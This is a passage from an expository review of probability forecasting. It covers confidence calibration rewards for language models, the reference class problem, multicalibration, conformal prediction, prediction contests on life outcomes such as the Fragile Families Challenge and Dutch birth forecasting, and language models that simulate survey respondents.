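| None beyond the released model | 46.4% | 0.435 |
| Reward for correctness only | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| Correctness and Brier score in one reward | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| Separate rewards | 60.8% | 0.128 |

Most of the gain in calibration comes from including any Brier term in the reward. The combined reward lowers accuracy by less than one point on average, though it lowered it by seven points on one benchmark, the 2024 AIME competition.

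Rewards for stated confidence are also limited because models tend to use only a few high numbers, and a reward cannot reinforce a number the model never tries. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that after such training, average confidence was only 9.7% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, although accuracy was 39.1% lower. The paper's remedy is to fine-tune the model on confidence targets based partly on how often it solves each question. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) does not use stated numbers. It rewards correct answers for agreeing with the model's other attempts and wrong answers for disagreeing with them, so that agreement can serve as the measure of confidence.

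## What a probability means for one person or one event

Two calibrated models can disagree about a defendant's risk of reoffending, just as two calibrated forecasters can disagree about tomorrow's rain. Suppose a court has records on 1,000 people released two years ago, of whom 450 reoffended. One model looks only at age, and another looks only at whether the person had an earlier conviction:

| Group | People | Reoffended | Age model | Record model |
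|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older, no earlier conviction | 400 | 100 (25%) | 30% | 30% |
| Older, earlier conviction | 100 | 50 (50%) | 30% | 60% |
| Younger, no earlier conviction | 100 | 50 (50%) | 60% | 30% |
| Younger, earlier conviction | 400 | 250 (62.5%) | 60% | 60% |

The age model forecast a 30% chance of reoffending for the 500 older people, and 150 of them reoffended. It forecast 60% for the 500 younger people, and 300 of them did. The record model's two groups have the same sizes and reoffending rates, so both models are calibrated and have a Brier score of 0.225. Yet an older defendant with an earlier conviction gets 30% from the age model and 60% from the record model.

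If one model gives a man a 60% chance of reoffending and another gives him 30%, his outcome can't show which model was right. Reoffending is twice as likely under the 60% forecast, and not reoffending is 1.75 times as likely under the 30% forecast, but neither result would be surprising under either one.

### The reference class problem

Half of the 100 people who share both of his characteristics reoffended, so 50% looks like a better answer than 30% or 60%. But if 20 of those 100 had a steady job, as he does, and only 4 of the 20 reoffended, his risk looks like 20%. A reference class is a group whose frequency is used as one member's probability. The reference class problem is that everyone belongs to many such classes with different frequencies, and the frequencies alone don't show which class to use.

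Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, asks what "the risk" is that a man called Sam will die in the next 12 months. An insurer can use the death rate among people who share characteristics such as Sam's age, sex and smoking habits. The answer then depends on which characteristics the insurer uses, and it may have to ignore other things it knows about Sam. Dawid calls the limit that the rate might approach as more characteristics are added "deep" risk, and finds little evidence that it exists. Evidence would be hard to collect because each added characteristic shrinks the matching group until only Sam is left.

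Hájek (2007) argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that people who treat probabilities as degrees of belief face a similar problem to those who define them as frequencies when they choose their initial beliefs. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, makes a related objection to a proposal that doctors treat a patient's probability as the doctor's own degree of belief. The doctor must still decide which objective considerations should determine that belief.

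### Why data do not determine an individual probability

The argument that records cannot reveal an individual's probability has three premises.

1. Each outcome happens once. The defendant either reoffends in the two years after this release or he doesn't, and both results are possible under any probability strictly between 0 and 1.
2. Records can therefore determine only averages over groups with many members. As Imrey and Dawid (2015), in *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk*, put it, a group's risk is the mean of its members' individual risks.
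3. Many different sets of individual risks have the same mean. If 50 of 100 people reoffended, each of them may have had a 50% risk, or 50 may have been certain to reoffend and 50 certain not to.

The records are therefore compatible with many different individual probabilities. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2023), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, describe two worlds that no record of dates and rainfall could distinguish. In one, every day has a 50% chance of rain. In the other, God chose half of all days at random before the start of time and made rain certain on those days and impossible on the rest.

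The third premise is the most open to challenge, because it holds only as long as nobody can identify the 50 people who were certain to reoffend. If employment separated them from the others, the averages for people with and without jobs would show it. The argument therefore shows that a forecast can be tested only on groups that somebody can identify, not that all individual forecasts are equally good.

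Dawid builds a positive account on this idea. He starts with a forecaster's individual probabilities and requires them to be calibrated on every subset of cases that the forecaster can pick out using the available information, such as all Tuesdays that follow two wet days. Any two forecasters who use the same information and pass all these tests must agree more and more closely as the sequence of cases grows. A risk in this sense depends on the information used, as irreducible error does. It can lie between 0 and 1 even if the world is deterministic, because the forecaster may not know what determines the outcome.

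The agreement holds only in the limit. A forecaster could change the numbers for any finite set of people and still pass, so the account gives no definite risk for one defendant. There is also no general method that guarantees forecasts that pass. For parole decisions, Dawid advises judging the assessor by how earlier forecasts turned out. He adds that a law could restrict assessments to a few specified characteristics. That would lose some detail, but a forecast for nine risk categories is much easier to check than one tailored to a single prisoner.

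### Correcting two models where they disagree

Roth and colleagues accept that data do not determine individual probabilities, but they show that two models cannot disagree about many people without exposing an error in at least one of them. Their procedure needs outcome data that neither model was trained on, and works as follows:

1. Find everyone for whom the two forecasts differ by more than a tolerance $\epsilon$. Stop if these people make up less than a share $\alpha$ of the population.
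2. Separate the people for whom model A's forecast is higher from those for whom model B's is higher.
3. In each of these two sets, compare each model's average forecast with the share of people who had the outcome. The models' averages differ by more than $\epsilon$, so at least one must be wrong by more than $\epsilon/2$.
4. Choose the model and the set for which the set's share of the population, times the squared error of the average, is largest. Shift that model's forecasts for everyone in the set by the size of the error.
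5. Return to step 1 with the corrected model.

With a tolerance of 5 points and $\alpha$ set to 5%, the court's two models disagree about 200 people. Among the 100 older people with an earlier conviction, the age model's average forecast is 30%, the other model's is 60%, and 50% reoffended. The age model is 20 points too low, so the procedure raises its forecast for this group to 50%. After three more corrections, both models forecast 50% for all 200 people.

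A correction of size $\Delta$ to a share $\mu$ of the population lowers the model's Brier score by exactly $\mu\Delta^2$. The first correction here lowers the score by $0.1 \times 0.2^2 = 0.004$, and by the end each model's score has fallen from 0.225 to 0.220. The procedure must stop because no Brier score can fall below zero. The proof shows that it makes at most $16(B_A+B_B)/(\alpha\epsilon^2)$ corrections, where $B_A$ and $B_B$ are the starting scores. In the court example, this limit is 57,600 and the procedure needed four corrections.

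The two models now agree, but both still give a 30% chance of reoffending to the 400 older people without a conviction, of whom only 25% reoffended. The procedure didn't catch this error because both models made it. Roth and colleagues stress that the procedure guarantees that the models will agree, but not that they will be correct.

The amount of data needed does not depend on how complicated the models are or how many features they use. Roth and colleagues call it modest, and it grows in proportion to $1/(\alpha^3\epsilon^2)$, up to logarithmic factors, but the constants are large. With $\alpha$ and $\epsilon$ both set to 5% and a confidence level of 95%, their bound requires about a billion cases to ensure that the final models disagree about no more than 10% of people. Real problems will usually need far fewer, because the bound covers the worst case. For the court, the observed share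 in a set of 100 people has a standard error of 5 points, which is small enough to expose an error of 20 points but barely small enough to expose one of 10.

Suppose the models end up agreeing about 99% of people but not about a man called Kasey. The guarantee doesn't help him. Roth and colleagues reply that a court can feasibly treat such people differently because there are few of them. It could send their cases to a panel of experts or use whichever forecast is more favourable to them. This is a reasonable policy, but it leaves Kasey's probability as uncertain as before.

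### Multicalibration

The court could also have found the age model's errors without a rival model, by checking its calibration separately among people with and without an earlier conviction. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, turned this into a general requirement called multicalibration. A predictor $p$ is multicalibrated for a collection of groups $\mathcal{C}$, with tolerance $\alpha$, if for every group $S$ in the collection and every forecast value $v$,

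$$\big|\,P(Y=1 \mid X \in S,\; p(X)=v) - v\,\big| \le \alpha.$$

The full definition exempts slices of a group that contain very few people. The groups may overlap, and they need not correspond to categories such as race or sex.

The paper's motivating example is a bank that predicts that everyone in a poor community has the community's average chance of repaying a loan. These forecasts are calibrated within the community, but they harm the residents who are likely to repay. The forecasts fail the test if the collection includes a group made up of those residents.

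The correction algorithm resembles the one for two models. It starts with any predictor and searches for a group and a forecast value where the observed frequency differs from the forecast by more than the tolerance. It then shifts the forecasts for those people and searches again. Every shift lowers the squared error, so the search ends, and the final predictor is no less accurate than the original. For the age model and a tolerance of 2 points, the algorithm would make four corrections and produce the rates in the table, including the 25% that the two-model procedure missed.

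Both the number of groups and their size limit what the algorithm can do. The amount of data it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. With 100 yes-or-no features, four of them can define a group in about 63 million ways, and the natural logarithm of 63 million is 18. But a plain search checks every group, so its running time grows in proportion to their number. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that a shortcut exists only if there is also an efficient way to find a rule in the collection that predicts noisy labels a little better than chance, which is a standard learning problem.

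Smaller groups require more data because fewer of the cases come from them. In the simplest bound from Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, the number of cases needed grows as $1/\gamma^6$, where $\gamma$ is the smallest group's share of the population, so halving that share multiplies the number by 64. They improve on this bound, but no method can check calibration in a group of one.

Multicalibration also has a benefit beyond fairness. Gopalan and Hu describe a result that, if the collection of groups is rich enough, a multicalibrated predictor performs about as well as the best of a class of simpler models under many different loss functions at once. However, two models can both be multicalibrated for the same groups and still disagree about many individuals. The procedure of Roth and colleagues can then be applied to the people the models disagree about.

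### Outcome indistinguishability

Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, ask what a forecast of 50% can mean if nobody can observe the true probability. Their answer compares real outcomes with simulated ones. For each person $x$, a computer draws an artificial outcome $\tilde{Y}$ that equals 1 with probability $p(x)$. A test $A$ receives a person together with an outcome, real or artificial, and accepts or rejects the pair. The predictor is outcome indistinguishable for a set of tests if every test in the set accepts real and artificial outcomes almost equally often:

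$$\big|\,P(A(X,Y)\text{ accepts}) - P(A(X,\tilde{Y})\text{ accepts})\,\big| \le \varepsilon.$$

Suppose a test accepts a record only when an older person with an earlier conviction reoffends. It accepts 5% of the court's real records (50 of 1,000), but would accept only 3% if the outcomes were simulated from the age model. The gap is 2 percentage points, so the age model fails if $\varepsilon$ is 1 percentage point.

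Dwork and colleagues define four levels, according to what the tests may use. They imagine a medical board that audits a program for forecasting five-year survival:

- If the board sees only patients' files and outcomes, passing is roughly equivalent to having the right average forecast in every group.
- If it also sees the forecast for each patient in the sample, passing is roughly equivalent to multicalibration.
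- The board may also be allowed to run the program on any patient it likes, including patients outside the sample.
- At the strictest level, it can read the program's code.

Programs that pass at the first two levels need not be much larger than the tests. For the two stricter levels, Dwork and colleagues construct programs whose size grows very quickly as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, and they prove under plausible assumptions that some such growth is unavoidable. They see this as a reason to let auditors query risk tools used in court, rather than see only the tools' past forecasts.

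More tests also require more data. Dwork and colleagues showed that it is enough to have a number of cases roughly proportional to $\log(\text{number of tests})/\varepsilon^4$, so halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies this number by about 16. In *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022), Hu, Peale and Reingold replaced the count of tests with a measure of how varied they are, and proved a matching lower limit. They suggest that developers with little data should choose tests for the errors that matter most. For example, a self-driving car's image classifier might be wrong only 1% of the time and still miss every parked vehicle.

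On this account, a 50% forecast for the older defendant with a conviction means that none of the agreed tests could distinguish the real records from simulated ones in which a coin toss decides whether people like him reoffend. The claim applies to the forecasts as a whole, and a new test could show it to be false.

### Conformal prediction

A forecaster can replace the probability with a range that should contain the outcome. Split conformal prediction turns any model's output into such ranges. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor predicting how far a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure.

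Suppose the doctor fits a model on some patients and sets nine others aside. For these nine, the model's predictions miss by 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 9 and 14 mmHg, from smallest to largest. For coverage of $1-\alpha$ with $n$ patients set aside, the recipe uses the miss at position $(1-\alpha)(n+1)$ in this list, rounded up. For 80% coverage that is position $0.8 \times 10 = 8$, a miss of 9 mmHg. If the model predicts a drop of 12 mmHg for a new patient, the doctor reports a range of 3 to 21 mmHg.

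The reason this works is simple. If the new patient is exchangeable with the nine, the new miss is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. It therefore has at least an 80% chance of being among the eight smallest. In general,

$$P\big(Y_{\text{new}} \in C(X_{\text{new}})\big) \ge 1-\alpha,$$

where $C(x)$ is the range for a patient with features $x$. This holds for any model and any distribution, although a poor model produces wide ranges. It also holds for small samples, but the range may then be useless. For 95% coverage with nine patients, the recipe asks for the tenth smallest of nine misses, and the range becomes infinite. At least 19 patients are needed.

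The guarantee is an average over all patients who might come to the clinic and all samples the doctor might have set aside. Like the limit on the hospital model's average error, it can hold even when the forecasts fail for a whole group. Barber and colleagues give an example with 95% coverage overall but 0% for patients under 25.

Barber and colleagues restate a proof that no method can usefully guarantee 95% coverage for each patient, whatever the distribution. When features vary continuously, any method with this guarantee must produce ranges of infinite expected length for almost every patient. No earlier patient had exactly the same features, so without further assumptions we cannot rule out from the data that the drug works quite differently for someone with exactly those features. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) lists similar impossibility results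 for estimating the average outcome at given features, which for a yes-or-no outcome is the individual's probability.

One compromise is to ask for 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of patients. A crude way to get it is to use ranges with 99.5% coverage overall, because even if all the misses fell in one such group, they would affect at most 5% of its members. But these ranges are very wide, and Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better if the guarantee must hold for every possible group of that size.

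Useful guarantees need either assumptions or a shorter list of groups. If outcomes change smoothly with the features, coverage for each individual can approach 95% as the data grow. Without that assumption, the doctor can choose groups in advance, such as patients under 25, and rank each group's prediction errors separately. For 95% coverage, each group then needs at least 19 of its own patients set aside.

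## How predictable individual lives are

Guarantees about groups do not establish how accurate forecasts of individual lives are in practice. Sociologists have tested this with prediction contests. The best known is the Fragile Families Challenge, which used a study that has followed families in large American cities since a child's birth around 2000. In 2017 the organisers gave contestants 12,942 facts about each family, collected up to age nine, and asked them to predict six outcomes at age 15, such as school grades and whether the household had suffered material hardship. Contestants could learn from the outcomes of 2,121 families, and the organisers scored the final entries on 1,591 others.

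The results, which Salganik and colleagues published in 2020, were poor. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, the best of 160 entries reached an $R^2$ of 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades and 0.03 for layoffs. As Cantrell and colleagues note, the winners only modestly beat a linear regression on four variables that an expert had chosen.

### 484 outcomes from one survey

Because six outcomes might have been an unlucky choice, Cantrell and colleagues used the same study in October 2026 to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, with thousands of models for each. On the five outcomes that both projects covered, their automated procedure did about as well as the winners of the Challenge.

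The median $R^2$ was 0.03. For 31% of the outcomes, the selected model predicted no better than the training average did. The median skill over a one-feature regression was 0.01, and only 0.06 even among the most predictable tenth of outcomes.

The one-feature regression beat the selected model for 31% of outcomes, even though the regression was one of the candidates. Cantrell and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of choosing between models. They have so far used only half of the families, about 2,100, and with so few cases the model that looks best in one part of the data is often not the best in another.

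Some outcomes were much easier to predict than others:

| Outcome at age 15 | $R^2$, selected model | $R^2$, one feature |
|---|---|---|
| Caregiver married to the child's other parent | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Measured height | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| Body mass index | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Skin colour | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| Household income | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Caregiver ever smoked regularly | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Asthma diagnosis | 0.46 | 0.45 |

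Most of these are bodily traits or circumstances that tend to persist, and one feature usually predicts them almost as well as the full procedure does. Height looks like the exception only because its benchmark, the child's sex, is weak. With the child's height percentile at age nine added, the benchmark predicts height as well as the complex models do.

Outcomes about parents had a median $R^2$ of 0.11, compared with 0.02 for outcomes about the teenagers. Parents were more predictable even on questions that were new at age 15, so the gap may exist because adult lives are more stable, rather than because the survey had asked parents the same questions before.

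These figures don't carry over directly to the tools that agencies use. Those tools often predict outcomes weeks or months ahead, which should be easier than predicting six years ahead. But an agency has to apply its model to later years, when old patterns may no longer hold, while Cantrell and colleagues trained and tested on the same cohort.

### Predicting births in the Netherlands

A few thousand families may be too few to learn from. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, September 2026) reports the results of a contest with far more data. Contestants used information up to 2020 to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a new child between 2021 and 2023.

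In the first part of the contest, 41 teams submitted 69 valid models based on a survey with more than 30,000 variables, including health, values, relationships and plans for children. The outcome was known for only 1,382 respondents, and the organisers kept 395 of these for the test. In the second part, 12 teams used government registers on the whole target population of 5.9 million. The registers cover income, jobs, education, housing and addresses, and link people to relatives, neighbours and colleagues. Teams could train on about 4 million people.

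The organisers scored the entries by F1. Precision is the share of people with a "yes" forecast who did have a child, and recall is the share of people who had a child for whom the forecast was "yes". F1 is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

The F1 score combines precision and recall. It is 1 for perfect forecasts and close to 0 if either precision or recall is close to 0. Of every 1,000 people in the registers, 150 had a child. The best model predicted a child for about 175 people and was right about 96 of them. Its precision is therefore 55% (96 of 175), its recall is 64% (96 of 150) and its F1 score is 0.59. Its accuracy is 87%, but predicting no child for everyone would give 85%.

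| Data | Forecast | Precision | Recall | F1 | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registers | "Yes" for everyone | 15% | 100% | 0.26 | – |
| Registers | Demographic regression | 49% | 12% | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Registers | Best model | 55% | 64% | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| Survey | "Yes" for everyone | 22% | 100% | 0.36 | – |
| Survey | Demographic regression | 39% | 18% | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Survey | Stated intentions only | 76% | 55% | 0.64 | 0.38 |
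| Survey | Best model | 91% | 66% | 0.76 | 0.53 |

Sivak and colleagues point out that the best models had three times the F1 of a regression on basic demographic facts such as age, partnership and number of children. The regression is also a weak benchmark, since its F1 is lower than that from predicting a birth for everyone. The regression predicts a birth only when the probability is above 50%, which is rare, whereas the winning team on the registers chose its cut-off to maximise F1. $R^2$ does not depend on a cut-off, and on the registers it rose from 0.15 to 0.35.

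Stated intentions are a much tougher benchmark. The survey asked people whether they expected to have more children and how soon they hoped to have the next one. A regression on these answers alone reached an F1 of 0.64, and only 38% of the submitted models beat it. The other survey variables could not replace these answers. When Sivak and colleagues removed all questions about intentions from the best model, its F1 fell from 0.76 to 0.65. For a model that used every available survey variable from 2017 onwards, the same change lowered F1 from 0.71 to 0.54.

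The survey model's F1 was higher than the register model's partly because births were more common among the survey respondents with known outcomes, and F1 rises with the base rate. After Sivak and colleagues matched the base rates, the survey model's F1 was 0.63, with a 95% interval from 0.56 to 0.69 that includes the register model's 0.59. Testing both models on the same people gives a cleaner comparison. On the survey's test group, the survey model had a lower mean squared error (0.09) than the register model (0.12), although the register model was trained on more than 2,000 times as many people.

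The team that won both parts used an ensemble of decision trees, a well-established method, with roughly 100 variables picked by hand. Two newer approaches each reached 0.57 on the registers. One was a transformer, the type of network behind language models, which its developers had first trained on 19 million life histories written as sequences of codes. The other was the language model Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on life histories in ordinary prose.

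The language model's score is weak evidence of how well language models can predict lives. Each history included a tree-based model's forecast, and the team attributes its result mainly to that forecast. Without it, the language model did worse in the team's own tests. The language model was also small, even by the standards of 2024, and memory and computing limits restricted each history to about three pages.

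### A ceiling from the biology of conception

A perfect score was never possible, because conception itself involves luck. Sivak and colleagues estimated how much this matters by simulating births in a world where they knew every cause:

1. They built an artificial population in which each agent copies the age, partnership status and intentions of a real woman in the survey.
2. They gave each agent a random monthly chance of conceiving, which declines with age, and a random age at which she becomes sterile. Both came from published studies of fertility.
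3. Every agent with a partner and a wish for a child within three years tries to conceive each month. Chance decides whether she does and whether the pregnancy ends in a live birth.
4. Agents without a partner have no births. Partnered agents who don't want a child have one only if contraception fails, which happens at random.
5. They fitted a logistic regression that predicts births from age, partnership and intentions, and measured its F1 on agents left out of the fitting.

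Births in this simulated world depend only on the regression's inputs and luck, so all of the regression's mistakes are due to luck and its F1 estimates the predictive ceiling. The ceiling depends on the share of births that come from failed contraception. If that share is 1%, the ceiling is 0.94 for the survey and 0.96 for the registers. If it is 17%, the estimated share of Dutch births that are unplanned for any reason, the ceilings are 0.86 and 0.88. At 17%, the simulation adds about 20 unplanned births to every 100 planned ones. The regression cannot predict these, so its recall on the survey drops from 98% to 83%.

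Even the lower ceiling is well above the best survey model's 0.76, but the true ceiling could be higher or lower than these estimates. Genes and health explain some of the differences in fertility that the simulation treats as luck, so better data could raise the ceiling. The estimates could also be too high, because the simulated couples never separate, postpone or change their minds. Sivak and colleagues think that this second error is larger and that the real ceiling is lower than estimated.

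The survey results show how much the simulation leaves out. Intentions together with age and partnership give an F1 of up to 0.94 among the simulated agents, while intentions alone gave 0.64 among real people. Much of that difference presumably comes from people who didn't do what they had planned, and we can't determine from reproductive biology whether better data would have identified them.

### Life2vec and the case for optimism

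Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues (2023) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives*. Their model, life2vec, is a transformer trained on Danish registers from 2008 to 2015. It represents each salary payment or hospital diagnosis as a short "sentence" of codes, and a person's life as a sequence of these sentences. The model first learns to fill in missing codes and to recognise whether events are in the right order, then learns a specific forecasting task.

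The main task was to predict which people aged 55 or younger would die in the four years after the records ended. Life2vec scored 0.41 on a version of the Matthews correlation adjusted for people whose fate is unknown because they emigrated or disappeared. A score of 1 means the yes-or-no forecasts are perfect, and 0 means they are no better than chance. Life2vec's score was 11% above the other models that Savcisens and colleagues tried. It also predicted people's answers to four questions about extraversion better than chance, and clearly beat a simpler neural network on two of them.

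Savcisens and colleagues conclude that accurate predictions about individuals are possible, while Sivak and colleagues call the performance of the best Dutch models moderate. Those models had ordinary Matthews correlations of 0.52 on the registers and 0.72 on the survey. The two teams' scores aren't strictly comparable, because deaths before 55 are much rarer than births, but their descriptions seem to differ more than their results do.

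The 11% margin comes from comparing life2vec with life tables, logistic regression and two kinds of neural network. The comparison did not include ensembles of decision trees, which narrowly beat a similar transformer in the Dutch contest.

Savcisens and colleagues looked at five people who died although the model had placed them in or near a low-risk group. Two died in accidents, one of a brain tumour, one of cervical cancer and one of a heart attack.

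A more recent model, *LifeSentence* (2026), was tuned from a language model on the histories of about 65,000 people in long-running surveys. It beat traditional models in an 18-task evaluation. This suggests that newer methods can improve predictions, but it does not show that the forecasts are good in absolute terms.

### Are lives inherently unpredictable?

The contests suggest but do not prove that most of what happens to people is luck. The data contained nearly everything that experts thought worth measuring, and dozens of teams tried every method they knew, but they ended up with similar scores and failed on the same people.

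In the Dutch registers, the top five models all missed the same 21% of the people who had a child. Sivak and colleagues combined the best models in three ways, but none improved the score. This is good evidence that the teams had got most of what they could out of these data. It doesn't show much about how predictable lives are, because models that lack the same information will make the same mistakes, as the two court models did when they overestimated the risk of older people without a conviction.

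The four best register models in the Dutch contest scored between 0.57 and 0.59. The survey model made better forecasts for the same people, so those scores were not a natural limit. The survey records whether people want a child, which is missing from the registers.

**Missing and badly measured information.** Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023) looked for the causes of failed predictions in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*. They interviewed 40 families from the Fragile Families study and deliberately included many children whose school grades were far above or below the best model's prediction. The lead interviewer in each case did not know the child's grades or the prediction. Grades run from 1 to 4, and all names are pseudonyms:

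| Child | Predicted | Actual | What the family described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lola | 3.04 | 3.75 | An elderly neighbour, grandparents and an aunt made up for a chaotic home |
| Hennessey | 2.71 | 1.25 | Violent conflict with her mother |
| Charles | 3.15 | 1.75 | He took online classes in the basement that term and played video games |

The survey had no question about the neighbour who looked after Lola before school, though it could have included one. Asked how close she felt to her mother, Hennessey chose the lowest option, "not very close", which put her in the same category as children with much milder problems. Charles's trouble began after the last survey used for the predictions, and his grades recovered once his mother had banned him from the basement.

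These stories show how a forecast can fail, but not how often it fails for each reason. Families can explain almost any grade afterwards, and one case of a helpful neighbour doesn't show that neighbours predict grades in general. Lundberg and colleagues say they found no short list of extra questions that would have greatly improved the predictions.

Noise in the outcome matters as well as noise in the features. Charles's grade describes one bad term, and a model of his school career could have predicted it only by luck. Cantrell and colleagues found a median $R^2$ of 0.06 for scales, which combine several survey questions, and 0.02 for other outcomes, as one would expect if random errors in single answers partly cancel out. The difference is small, though, so noisy answers are unlikely to be the main problem.

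One objection to the American study is that it had too few families. Lundberg and colleagues calculate that even if an expert cut the 12,942 features to 1,000 and allowed only simple effects and interactions between pairs, the model would have 500,500 coefficients to estimate from 2,121 families. Recording more about each family would not necessarily help. Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that extra features make a model harder to fit, which increases the uncertainty due to ignorance.

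The Dutch results weaken the objection. Sivak and colleagues retrained the best register model on samples of different sizes. With a sample as small as the survey's, its F1 was 0.50. The score rose as the sample grew to about 100,000 people and hardly improved after that. The survey model's gains became small after about 1,000 people.

But these curves describe two particular models with about 100 hand-picked variables each. A method that learned from the raw records might need far more people before it levelled off. Very large samples may also still improve predictions. Sivak and colleagues fed the register model's forecasts into a survey model, at first using only variables that both sources had. Training the register model on 500,000 people brought no gain, but training it on all 4 million raised the survey model's F1 from 0.63 to 0.65. Adding the variables found only in the registers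 raised it to 0.68.

How predictable life outcomes are may depend on which outcomes are chosen and whose lives are studied. The Fragile Families sample consists largely of poor urban families, and contestants predicted outcomes in adolescence, an unsettled time. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite a study by Zheng and Cheng of people in their forties, in which predictions of hourly wages had an $R^2$ of 0.53, although income and employment were hard to predict.

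Predictability also depends on the exact question and the time horizon. Yan and Rahal (2024) observe in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* that it is easier to forecast whether someone will have a child than when. In the Dutch contest, the best register model identified a smaller share of births the later they occurred in the three-year period. Forecasts of the same event for the same person can have very different limits over the next month and the next decade.

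Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that, with the data usually available, forecasts of individual outcomes will often beat chance but are likely to be inaccurate overall, particularly for young and marginalised people. The evidence supports this conclusion, but the contests don't show that lives are inherently unpredictable.

Yan and Rahal go further and argue that nobody can know where the limit is. They divide a forecast's error into four parts, which come from badly measured outcomes, missing or badly measured features, an imperfect model, and chance. A contest measures only the total error. Researchers could attribute the remaining error to chance only if they knew they had eliminated the other three parts, and they have no way to check this.

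This argument undermines confident optimism just as much. Yan and Rahal suggest that life trajectories may one day become trivial to predict, but if nobody knows the limit, nobody can know whether that will happen. The argument doesn't make every estimate of the limit worthless, though. The Dutch simulation estimated some of the effect of chance from medical knowledge instead of inferring it from failed forecasts. Some obstacles to prediction are also plainly harder to remove than others. A better survey could have included a question about Lola's neighbour, but no survey of Charles at nine could have recorded where he would sit six years later.

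### Whether to use such forecasts

A forecast can be useful even if it is often wrong. Suppose a Dutch health service wants to send advice on folic acid to people who will soon have a child, and it can write to 175 of every 1,000 residents. It would reach about 26 future parents by picking residents at random and 96 by using the best register model. With the model, the other 79 letters would go to people who don't have a child in that period, which does little harm.

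Bail is the best-known case with higher stakes. Judges already have to predict what defendants will do if released, so a model's forecast would replace a person's. According to Lundberg and colleagues, Kleinberg and colleagues estimated in 2018 that replacing judges' bail decisions with a model's could cut the number of people in pre-trial detention by 40%, without more crime and with smaller racial disparities. If that is right, the model would improve on judges' decisions despite being far from perfect. But the estimate doesn't come from an experiment, and it is hard to check because nobody observes what detained people would have done if released.

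Wang, Kapoor and colleagues make the opposing case in *Against Predictive Optimization* (2024). They argue that when institutions base decisions about individuals on predictions of what those people will do, they fail to deliver the accuracy, efficiency and fairness they promise. In their account, the forecasts are often inaccurate, and the recorded outcome may not be what the institution cares about, as when a court uses arrests to stand in for crimes. A forecast that someone will fail does not show what would help them. People also have little chance to contest a decision that rests on a statistical pattern.

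Some of these objections also apply to human judgement. A judge's guess can be inaccurate and hard to contest, and defenders of prediction tools can fairly ask what the critics would use instead. Other objections remain even if the model is more accurate than the judge. If arrests reflect where the police patrol, a model that predicts arrests very well may still be predicting the wrong thing. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) proposes that agencies answer a series of questions about whether the task is legitimate and the data suitable before they build anything.

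The harm a mistake does matters at least as much as the number of mistakes. If the 175 people on the health service's list were defendants and were jailed instead of sent a letter, the same error rate would put 79 people in jail for something they were not going to do. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore treat the use of a score as a separate claim that needs its own evidence. The decision rule must reflect the benefits and drawbacks of acting, be fair to different groups and have no harmful side effects compared with the alternatives. They also warn against too much pessimism, because an agency that dismisses useful forecasts may spend its money less effectively.

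Lundberg and colleagues recommend judging a tool by whether decisions made with it lead to better outcomes, which accuracy alone cannot show. An agency should first do an easier check and compare the tool with a very simple model. In Cantrell and colleagues' data, a regression on one feature usually did about as well as the best of thousands of models. An agency that finds the same can use the simple rule, and the people it affects will at least be able to see why they were chosen.

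## Language models that simulate people's answers and choices

Forecasting what someone will say in a survey this week should be easier than forecasting their life six years ahead. Researchers now use language models for this task. They want to know what people would answer, or what they would choose in an experiment, without having to ask them all. There are three main methods:

1. Describe a person in the prompt, for example as a 45-year-old Republican nurse in Ohio, and ask the model to answer as that person would.
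2. Add what the person has actually said, such as an interview transcript or hundreds of earlier survey answers. Researchers call the result a digital twin.
3. Fine-tune the model, which means training it further, on records of what many people said or chose in past studies.

### Three different targets

Headline figures mix three targets: a group's average answer, the effect of a treatment on that average, and one person's deviation from it. A simulator can be excellent at the first and nearly useless for the third. Suppose four cyclists and four drivers rate a planned congestion charge from 0 to 10, and a simulator answers for each of them:

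| | First person | Second | Third | Fourth | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclists, real | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 6 |
| Cyclists, simulated | 7 | 5 | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| Drivers, real | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 4 |
| Drivers, simulated | 5 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 |

The simulated averages for cyclists and drivers both match the real ones exactly. But within each group, the correlation between real and simulated answers is only 0.14. The simulator's average error is 2 points, the same as guessing 6 for every cyclist and 4 for every driver. Its mean squared error is 6.5, which is worse than the 5 from that guess.

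Some common measures hide the problem. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) defines accuracy as one minus the average absolute error divided by the scale's range. By that definition, this simulator is 80% accurate. The correlation across all eight people is 0.33 because it also reflects the difference between cyclists and drivers.

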